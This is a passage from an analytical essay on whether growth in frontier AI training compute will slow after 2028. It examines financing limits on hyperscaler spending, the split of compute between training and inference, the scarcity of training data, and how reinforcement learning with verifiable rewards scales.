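A developer could afford the 2028 system on current budgets. The payment of $33 billion a year is two-thirds of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The repayment period affects the payment more than the interest rate does. A rate of 8.5% would raise the payment only to about $36 billion, but it would rise to $52 billion if lenders feared that chips would lose their value quickly and wanted their money back in three years.

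If the 2030 system made up a third of a developer's compute budget, the full budget would be about $545 billion a year, and the developer would need at least that much revenue to cover it. To reach that level, Anthropic would have to increase its reported run rate 1.7-fold every year for four years. That is much slower than its recent growth, so Nesov's 2030 figure no longer looks impossible. But a company with half a trillion dollars in annual sales would arguably be the transformative commercial success that his forecast excludes. If so, strong revenue growth makes the forecast's main condition less likely to hold but doesn't refute the calculation.

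### The case for a financing limit

Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the few very large companies that own the largest data centers. Their capital spending was on track to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Actual spending in the first quarter of 2026 was within 1% of Epoch AI's February projection.

Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, has grown about 23% a year. If these trends continue, the group's spending will overtake its cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In June, Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was close to it, while Microsoft was not projected to reach it until the third quarter of 2028. The Next Web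 (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, had fallen to $1.2 billion over twelve months from about $26 billion a year earlier.

The five companies can keep spending after they cross the line. All are profitable, their profits are growing, and they can still use savings, borrow or sell shares. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards debt, share sales and large leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*. But a company that raises money outside has to keep convincing investors as well as its own management.

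Analysts forecast a plateau in hyperscaler capital spending at about the date Nesov gives. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Nesov's 2030 system would take a third of the hyperscalers' expected spending for 2029 and 2030 combined. But analysts have been too cautious before. In January 2026, they expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending that year, and by July they expected about $730 billion. The plateau after 2027 may only reflect their reluctance to forecast growth several years ahead.

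Epoch AI estimates that total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require spending to rise 4 / 1.49 = 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

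Some people in the industry already see capital as the main bottleneck. The Information took this view after a panel with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Such companies have to borrow heavily each time they expand, so they feel a shortage of capital well before Google or Microsoft does.

### What a loss of confidence would do

The analysis *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the buildout to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow to buy a company and repay the debt from its earnings. Such a deal fails if earnings disappoint, borrowing becomes more expensive, or returns take longer than lenders will wait. The comparison fits developers and chip-rental companies better than it fits hyperscalers, which have other profitable businesses to fall back on.

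If lenders came to doubt that AI revenue would keep growing, projects under construction would mostly continue, because their funding is committed and half-finished buildings earn nothing. New projects would have to rely more on guarantees from suppliers, but the suppliers' own earnings depend on the same boom, so their guarantees would lose value when lenders most wanted them. The collateral would also lose value if several developers defaulted together, because lenders would be selling racks into a market full of used chips.

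The effect on the largest training systems would depend on how far spending fell. If the hyperscalers could raise no outside money but still spent all their operating cash flow, and that cash flow kept growing 23% a year, the computing power they bought each year would grow 1.23 × 1.49 = 1.8-fold. That is well below recent rates but still much faster than Nesov's 1.4. Growth of 1.4-fold requires spending to stay flat. If budgets fell, new systems could be smaller than existing ones for a few years.

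Existing chips would still be available after a crash, though, and developers with money could rent them cheaply from developers without it. Rivals already rent chips to each other. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A crash could therefore concentrate compute among fewer developers and let the survivors' largest training runs keep growing for a time, if the chips are close enough together or well enough connected to form one system.

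There are early signs of caution about compute spending. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after its heavy spending, while investors rewarded Anthropic for its restraint. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it is better to lose customers for a while than to go bankrupt by overestimating demand. Anthropic has since increased its spending faster than OpenAI, so this caution has not held back growth so far.

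### Dividing compute between uses

A training run occupies a system for a few months, and the chips can serve users or run experiments for the rest of their service life. At the yearly payments calculated above, a 3.5-month run on the $140 billion system costs about $10 billion, so a developer doesn't have to justify the system's full price by the expected earnings of one model.

The same flexibility lets developers make their largest runs bigger without a larger budget, by moving compute from other uses. Epoch AI compiled data on how three companies spent their compute budgets in 2025, using an estimate for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the other two. R&D compute covers both final training runs and experiments.

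| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and probably half or more by 2026, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. Final training runs use only a minority of R&D compute, so they make up an even smaller share of the total.

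Giving the largest run a growing share of total compute could temporarily postpone the slowdown. With a fixed budget, total compute grows 1.4-fold a year, so that share would have to grow 3.55 / 1.4 = 2.5-fold a year to keep the largest run on its trend of 3.55-fold annual growth.

| Increase in the largest run's share | Example | Time the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | from 10% to 20% | 9 months |
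| 3-fold | from 10% to 30% | 14 months |
| 5-fold | from 10% to 50% | 21 months |

Extending training runs from Nesov's 3.5 months to the practical limit of about nine would also help, keeping training compute on trend for another year. Together with a threefold increase in share, this could postpone a slowdown from 2028 to about 2030. Growth would still fall to 1.4-fold after that, because neither change can be repeated for long.

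Developers have good reasons not to shift that much compute. They find better methods through experiments, and a developer that cut them would risk using an inferior design in its largest run. Taking compute from inference means turning away paying customers, which reduces the revenue that lenders look at. Demand already exceeds supply. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI had closed its video model Sora partly to free up compute and that Anthropic had begun metering use during weekday peak hours.

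So far, spending has probably shifted from training toward inference. If inference at OpenAI rose from a quarter to half of compute spending, the share left for research and training fell by a third, which cancels about four months of growth at 3.55-fold a year. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that developers dislike this trend, because a company that spends most of its compute on inference implicitly admits that training better models is no longer worth the money. If investors stopped funding growth, however, developers would find inference the hardest part of the budget to cut, because it would pay for itself.

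## Whether there is enough training data for larger runs

A larger training run needs more data as well as more money, power and chips. The scaling law assumes that model size and data grow together, but the amount of text on the web grows far more slowly than training compute. Nesov expects natural text to run out around the time budgets stop rising.

### How much data a run needs

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. If the best model for a given amount of compute has r tokens per active parameter, then N = D / r, and the best dataset has

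D = √(C × r / 6)

tokens. If r stays constant, a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data. On Nesov's trend of 3.55-fold growth in compute a year, the data requirement grows 1.9-fold a year. Web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Even after a slowdown to 1.4-fold growth in compute, the requirement would grow 18% a year.

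Researchers measure r, the best number of training tokens per parameter, by training models of different sizes with the same compute and seeing which has the lowest loss. The smaller models are trained on more tokens. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that r was about 20, while Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B was 40. Both figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

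MoE models need more training data than dense models trained with the same compute. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models in which 0 to 98% of the experts, the blocks of parameters that an MoE model chooses between, were inactive for each token. With the same compute, models with a larger share of inactive experts reached a lower loss, and the best ones had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. Inactive parameters let a model store more while adding almost no FLOP, so it is better to shrink the active part and use the freed compute to train on more tokens.

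Nesov reads one of their charts as showing that r is about 3 times its value for a dense model when one expert in eight is active, and 6 times when one in 32 is. He multiplies Meta's figure of 40 by these factors. The table shows the formula's results for his 2026 and 2028 runs.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Data for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Data for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
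| Dense, Llama ratio | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 8 active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| MoE, 1 in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The MoE rows are long extrapolations. Abnar and colleagues used at most 10²¹ FLOP per run, four million times less than Nesov's run for 2026. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) allows a rough check, because it gives formulas for the best dataset size, fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

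dense: D = 15.26 × C^0.458
MoE with 7.8% of experts active: D = 5.22 × C^0.491

Extrapolated to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, these formulas give 66 trillion tokens for a dense model and 180 trillion for the MoE model. The MoE model needs 2.7 times as much data, slightly more than the 2.4 times in Nesov's sparsest case. But its total is less than half of his 400 trillion, because the dense models in this study also needed much less data than Meta's. At 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the MoE formula gives about 620 trillion. The best ratio evidently depends on the dataset and training method as well as on sparsity.

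Researchers also disagree about how sparse a model should be. Most of the evidence favors sparser models. Loss kept falling as models became sparser in *Towards Greater Leverage*, in the experiments of Abnar and colleagues, and in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), which tested models with up to 79 billion parameters. But *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) concludes from 446 experiments that 20–43% of parameters should be active, which would mean that MoE models need much less data. Sarkar, Tang and Zha also found that very sparse models use chips less efficiently, so on a small cluster of Nvidia B200 chips, the best model was less sparse than the FLOP count alone suggested. A developer short of data could also choose a denser model and give up some of the efficiency of MoE.

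Developers often train a model on more tokens than the formula recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve to users. This raises the data requirement further.

### How much text there is

Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion tokens before 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the whole indexed web held about 500 trillion, not counting duplicates. Its estimates ranged from 100 trillion for text in existing collections to 3,000 trillion with private data included. It expected the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030.

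Much of this text is of little use. FineWeb, a public dataset of web text, excludes about 85% of the tokens its creators started with. The same filter would leave 36 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and 75 trillion of the indexed web. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout may therefore have already trained on about as much text as all the useful text in Common Crawl, though filters differ and training datasets also contain other material.

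*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that training datasets would match the stock of public human-written text in 2026. Disclosed datasets are still far smaller than 500 trillion tokens, so that date looks too early for raw text, but it could be about right for high-quality text.

Copyright could make the best text scarcer, because books and newspapers are the most exposed to it and are among the most carefully edited sources. Epoch AI doubts that copyright will greatly reduce the total supply, since individual authors can rarely prove that a developer used their work, and large publishers can sell licences.

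### Training on the same text several times

The simplest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues expressed the value of repeated text as an equivalent amount of new text:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. The first repeats are worth almost as much as new text, and later ones add less and less. Nesov concludes from the study that five passes are about as good as one pass over five times as much text, and that up to 15 passes still help somewhat. If R* is 15, for example, five passes are worth one pass over 4.5 times as much unique text, and 14 passes are worth one pass over 9.7 times as much.

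Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide 200 trillion, half of what Nesov's sparsest 2026 model needs. The less sparse model could get the 280 trillion it needs from six passes over 46 trillion. The 2028 run would take 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which by the formula is equivalent to only about 970 trillion unique tokens. Nesov doubts that this would work well.

One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* objected that the study's datasets had fewer than a trillion tokens. Larger datasets may already contain the same information in different words. For example, a model trained on ten explanations of the Schrödinger equation may learn little physics from ten more. The reader guessed that a dataset of 10 trillion tokens might be repeated only once before returns diminish.

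Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this kind of redundancy, since they measure how much a model gains from more unique text, however unoriginal. He also pointed to a test in which training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia worked better than training once on the whole dataset. Developers could therefore repeat their best text many times and the rest only once or twice. Neither reply shows how many times developers can usefully train on a dataset of tens of trillions of tokens.

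Newer experiments suggest that the 2023 formula is too optimistic about many passes. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff's team left out most of the runs in which repetition had made the model worse. Such a model overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. They added a penalty for overfitting to the scaling law, which in its simplest form is

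P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. Larger models suffer more from repetition, and larger datasets reduce the harm. In the most detailed version, the harm grows faster than in proportion to the number of repeats.

They then tested each formula's recommendations. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 formula recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. Their own formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model had 8% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. When data is limited, enlarging the model can work better than repeating the text more times.

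The simple penalty partly supports the reader's objection. If model and dataset grow in proportion, the penalty for each repeat stays the same while the benefit of additional tokens shrinks, so fewer passes are worthwhile at larger scale. But the detailed version treats dataset size separately, and even the largest dataset in these experiments was several thousand times smaller than Llama 4 Scout's. The models tested were also dense, and a 1-in-32 MoE model might overfit sooner because it has many more total parameters than a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

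### Learning more from limited text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They started with 200 million tokens. With standard methods, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it overfitted. They solved this problem by using about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling, helped further.

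| Method | Best loss | Data the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much data would. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but a single model can learn from an ensemble's output. One such model kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble eight times its size.

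The methods also worked on an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and their ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

Baron and colleagues studied the more realistic case in which compute is limited too. On 100 million tokens, the earlier method of Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute raised the loss. By adjusting settings for each scale and using ensembles, Baron and colleagues reached 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and less than 3.20 at 10²⁰, so more compute still reduced the loss without any new text.

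These are tiny datasets by current standards. Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage at every size they tried, but the largest was 1.6 billion tokens. However, the experiments represent a far more severe shortage than developers will face in 2028. At the Chinchilla ratio, Baron and colleagues' 100 million tokens are enough for a run of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, but they used over 30,000 times that much compute. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 100 trillion unique tokens would use 17 times the normal amount at that ratio, or 200 times at Nesov's highest ratio. The fivefold gain in data efficiency is therefore probably out of reach in 2028, but developers would also need a smaller gain.

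The best combination of these methods depends on the price of text. Bryant (2026) calculated in *Practical Scaling Laws* that as data becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards smaller datasets and more passes over them. Other architectures may tolerate repeated data better or worse. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) develops a scaling law for training diffusion models on limited data. These models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token.

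### Synthetic data

Developers can also have models write new training text. This works best for the kinds of task used in RLVR, because a program can check the results and developers can keep only the correct ones. Epoch AI argues that the method could also work in other fields, because judging a text is often easier than writing one.

The cost depends on how much computation goes into each token. Epoch AI considered a model with N parameters and D training tokens that writes the data for a successor with ten times its training compute. The successor should have √10 times as many parameters and tokens. Epoch AI assumed that the older model could write text of the required quality if it used ten times its normal inference compute, for example by reasoning step by step. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the costs are:

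generating the data: 2 × N × (√10 × D) × 10 ≈ 63 × N × D
training the successor: 6 × (√10 × N) × (√10 × D) = 60 × N × D

Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute needed for a model. A developer could make up for this in about seven months if compute grew 3.55-fold a year, or in two years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI acknowledged that this is speculative. Nobody had shown that the method worked for pretraining at frontier scale, and additional compute improves the data only as long as the checks are reliable. Models trained too heavily on model-written text can also deteriorate, a problem called model collapse. Kim and colleagues avoided it by mixing generated text with the original. A 300-million-parameter model trained on this mixture did better than the model of the same size that had written the generated text. That experiment again started from only 200 million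 tokens, so synthetic data looks promising but remains unproven as a replacement for hundreds of trillions of tokens.

### Images, video and Epoch AI's higher estimate

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps as many images. At an assumed 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add roughly 400 trillion tokens, almost as much as all indexed text. Audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion. The token count is uncertain because it depends on how compactly a model encodes a picture. One multimodal model, Chameleon-34B, used 1,024 tokens per image.

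It is also unclear how much video would improve a model's programming or scientific reasoning. Epoch AI found some evidence that training on speech and text together helps, but little research on whether training on one kind of data improves performance on another. A reader of Nesov's essay cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that current pretraining suits text much better than video, because a video frame contains far more detail to predict than a word. Transcripts of speech are more likely to help, because they are text.

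Epoch AI estimated that all types of human-made data, with several training passes over them, will provide 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The high end assumes a stock of 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video, which doubles by 2030. It also assumes that filtering removes 80% of the data and that developers train on the rest ten times.

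Nesov's figures look far more pessimistic than Epoch AI's, mostly because Epoch AI used the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Solving the data formula for compute gives C = 6 × D² / r, so raising the ratio r from 20 to 240 cuts the largest run by a factor of 12. The table shows the largest run that each amount of data supports.

| Effective tokens | r = 20 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion (Llama 4 Scout's dataset, five passes) | 1 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
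| 400 trillion (Epoch AI's low end) | 5 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 500 trillion (indexed web, one pass) | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 20,000 trillion (Epoch AI's high end) | 1 × 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³¹ |

At the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, there would be just enough data to train a dense model at the scale of Nesov's 2028 run, or a very sparse one at the scale of his 2026 run. Compute in the formula grows with the square of the data, so a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in compute. The high end is right only if low-quality text, video and ten passes over the same data are all nearly as useful as good new text. The experiments on repetition make that doubtful, so the low end is more plausible for 2028.

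### Lower returns or an end to progress

Running out of new text would not stop larger runs from improving models. One part of the loss falls as the model grows and another falls as the data grows, so more compute can still reduce the first. Suppose each part is half of the removable loss and shrinks with the 0.3 power of model size or data, respectively. The Chinchilla study found a similar exponent, 0.34, for model size. The middle column below uses the 2023 formula with R* = 15 to value repeated text and ignores overfitting.

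| Increase in compute | Enough new data | Same data, repeated | Same data, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100-fold | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The third tenfold increase reduces the loss by 0.15 with new data, 0.12 with repeated data and 0.06 with a single pass. Given the evidence on overfitting, the true figure for limited data is probably between 0.06 and 0.12, provided that developers tune weight decay well. The shortage of data would then lower the return on each further tenfold increase by between a fifth and a little more than half. That is a substantial reduction, and it could make investors less willing to pay for larger pretraining runs, but larger runs would still reduce the loss.

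Slower growth in compute would ease the data shortage. Since the data requirement grows with the square root of compute, five useful passes over the same text would support a 25-fold increase in compute after new text runs out. That increase would take two and a half years if compute grew 3.55-fold a year, and nearly ten years if it grew 1.4-fold a year.

A second 2,000-fold increase in compute, which Nesov expects to take until about 2050, would multiply the data requirement by 45. His sparsest model would then need about 63,000 trillion tokens, three times Epoch AI's high estimate for 2030. Even a dense model at the Chinchilla ratio would need 18,000 trillion tokens. Unless synthetic data or more data-efficient methods work at that scale, the second increase would improve pretraining much less than the first.

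## Whether reinforcement learning and inference open new room for compute

RLVR uses problems whose answers a program can check, so it needs no new text. It could give developers a use for larger training systems after pretraining runs short of data. How much more compute they could use this way depends on what a model can learn from such problems and how much compute that learning takes.

### One round of RLVR

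Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical round. They take 48 problems from a set of about 53,000 in mathematics. The model makes 16 attempts at each, reasoning for up to 12,288 tokens before it writes a solution. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In their basic version, each attempt then gets a score relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

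advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, and the next round starts from the updated model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the model's training.

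A model learns far less per token this way than in pretraining, where every token of text corrects its prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the gap in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A reward for success or failure provides at most one bit for a whole attempt:

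information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of success. The result is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, RLVR provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than pretraining. With attempts of a million tokens, which Ord considers realistic for long software tasks, the maximum is 3 million times less than pretraining.

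These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of the text on the web is worthless, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is always useful. Developers can also give partial credit. He guesses that RLVR teaches a narrow set of skills very well but adds little outside them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found something similar when they trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse.

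### Whether RLVR only brings out existing ability

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov raised the possibility that RLVR mostly brings out abilities the base model already has after pretraining. If so, a slowdown in pretraining would limit RLVR as well.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then for one problem

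pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is 99.9%. After training, it might have a 70% chance of solving six of the problems and no chance of solving the other four. Its pass@1 would rise to 42%, while its pass@128 would fall to 60%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. The researchers also read the base model's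 solutions to 25 very hard problems from one test and found correct reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every k they tried.

Nesov noticed that the curves crossed somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, and that longer training, if anything, moved the crossing to fewer attempts. He suggested that the base model's score at the crossing might be a ceiling for any amount of RLVR. He also cited the s1 study, in which training on 1,000 worked solutions brought models to about the level of those trained with RLVR. A set that small can hardly teach much mathematics, so the models probably had most of the ability already. But a stronger model had written the solutions, so s1 is a case of distillation and weaker evidence about RLVR.

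Later work found cases where reinforcement learning raised pass@k even at high k. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. On most mathematics tests, however, they saw the same decline at high k that Yue and colleagues had found.

In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that the strategy was new, because one that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 85% of cases. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RLVR can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has. For example, if training raises the chance of a rare but correct strategy from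 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 on that problem goes from about 10% to nearly 100%.

The length of training may matter too. The runs behind Nesov's crossing points lasted 150 to 450 steps. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, trained a model for roughly 2,100 steps and reported success on tasks that the base model failed regardless of the number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RLVR can take a model beyond its base if the training problems are in the right order. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model, so these results don't contradict their measurements. But the results count against their broader conclusion that a trained model's reasoning ability remains bounded by its base model's.

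For long tasks, the distinction between eliciting and creating an ability matters less than it seems, because training that only makes existing skills more reliable can make a practically impossible task feasible. If a task has 100 steps and all of them have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time.

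Leading models kept improving quickly in 2026 at research mathematics and long software tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, notes that the length of task models can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures as a "time horizon", doubles every few months. This progress makes a low ceiling on RLVR less plausible, since such a ceiling would mean that base models could complete the same tasks within a few hundred attempts. But outsiders can't test this, because the leading developers publish neither their base models nor how they divide training compute. Better pretraining, distillation or more inference compute could explain part of the progress. Nesov pointed out that even o1 and o3, OpenAI's first two generations of reasoning model, probably had different base models.

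### Scaling curves for RLVR

When Nesov wrote, nobody had published a scaling law for RLVR. Khatri and colleagues supplied one a few months later, from experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the pass rate R on new problems of the same type follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RLVR, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. When fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the curve closely predicted the second half.

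The formula implies that gains from more compute level off at a ceiling. If B is 1, a model has made half of its total gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times as much compute and 99% at a hundred times. But the ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one method. Calculating a model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger base model also helps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that Khatri and colleagues' MoE model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RLVR compute. Developers can also move to harder problems, which starts a new curve. RLVR can therefore make use of more compute if pretraining, methods and the supply of problems also improve, but a developer that only runs the same training for longer soon gains very little.

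It is uncertain how far this applies to leading models. Even at full speed, 100,000 GPU-hours on Blackwell chips provide about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Cheng and colleagues also found that curves fitted early in training predicted later results well for some subjects and training mixes but not for others.

### The one-time gain

RLVR compute could grow very fast at first because it started so small. DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute on RLVR for R1-Zero as on pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. OpenAI increased its RLVR compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Such increases add little to total training compute while RLVR is a small part of it. Once RLVR uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

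The table holds pretraining compute constant and increases RLVR compute tenfold at each step. The last two columns show how long total compute would take to grow enough for each increase, at the two growth rates in Nesov's forecast.

| RLVR compute as a share of pretraining | Increase in total compute | Time at 3.55x a year | Time at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09x | 1 month | 3 months |
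| 10% to 100% | 1.8x | 6 months | 21 months |
| 1 to 10 times | 5.5x | 16 months | 5 years |
| 10 to 100 times | 9.2x | 21 months | 6.6 years |

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated that developers had already increased RLVR compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once RLVR uses as much compute as pretraining, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000. Ord cited an xAI chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already reached that point, and thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it.

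Nesov accepts the same accounting. In later comments he suggested that RLVR catching up with pretraining could explain the recent acceleration in time horizons. If the effect ends once RLVR has caught up, it will have moved the longer trend forward by less than a year. He also left open whether RLVR will begin to create abilities at larger scale, as reinforcement learning did in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. If it does, RLVR could use most of the compute of his 2028 system.

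Ord and Nesov disagree mainly about pretraining. Ord thinks larger pretraining runs have already brought fewer practical benefits than the industry expected, and points out that OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5. Nesov expects pretraining to keep improving models until budgets stop growing. His figures are a reason not to dismiss it yet, because each of the early GPT generations used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, while GPT-4.5 used only about 15 times as much as GPT-4. A run on the Abilene system could use 200 times as much as GPT-4, which would be the first full generational increase since that model.

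Ord and Nesov also differ on timing. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected RLVR compute to grow tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, with enough compute available for another tenfold increase after that. He therefore predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027, so the rapid progress of 2026 is not strong evidence against his view. He expects compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half overall. Nesov expects most of the slowdown to come after 2028 to 2030, when money runs short.

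### How much compute a given gain takes

Ord's case also rests on an estimate of how poorly RLVR scales. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RLVR compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RLVR compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Comparisons between models also fit it. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RLVR as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

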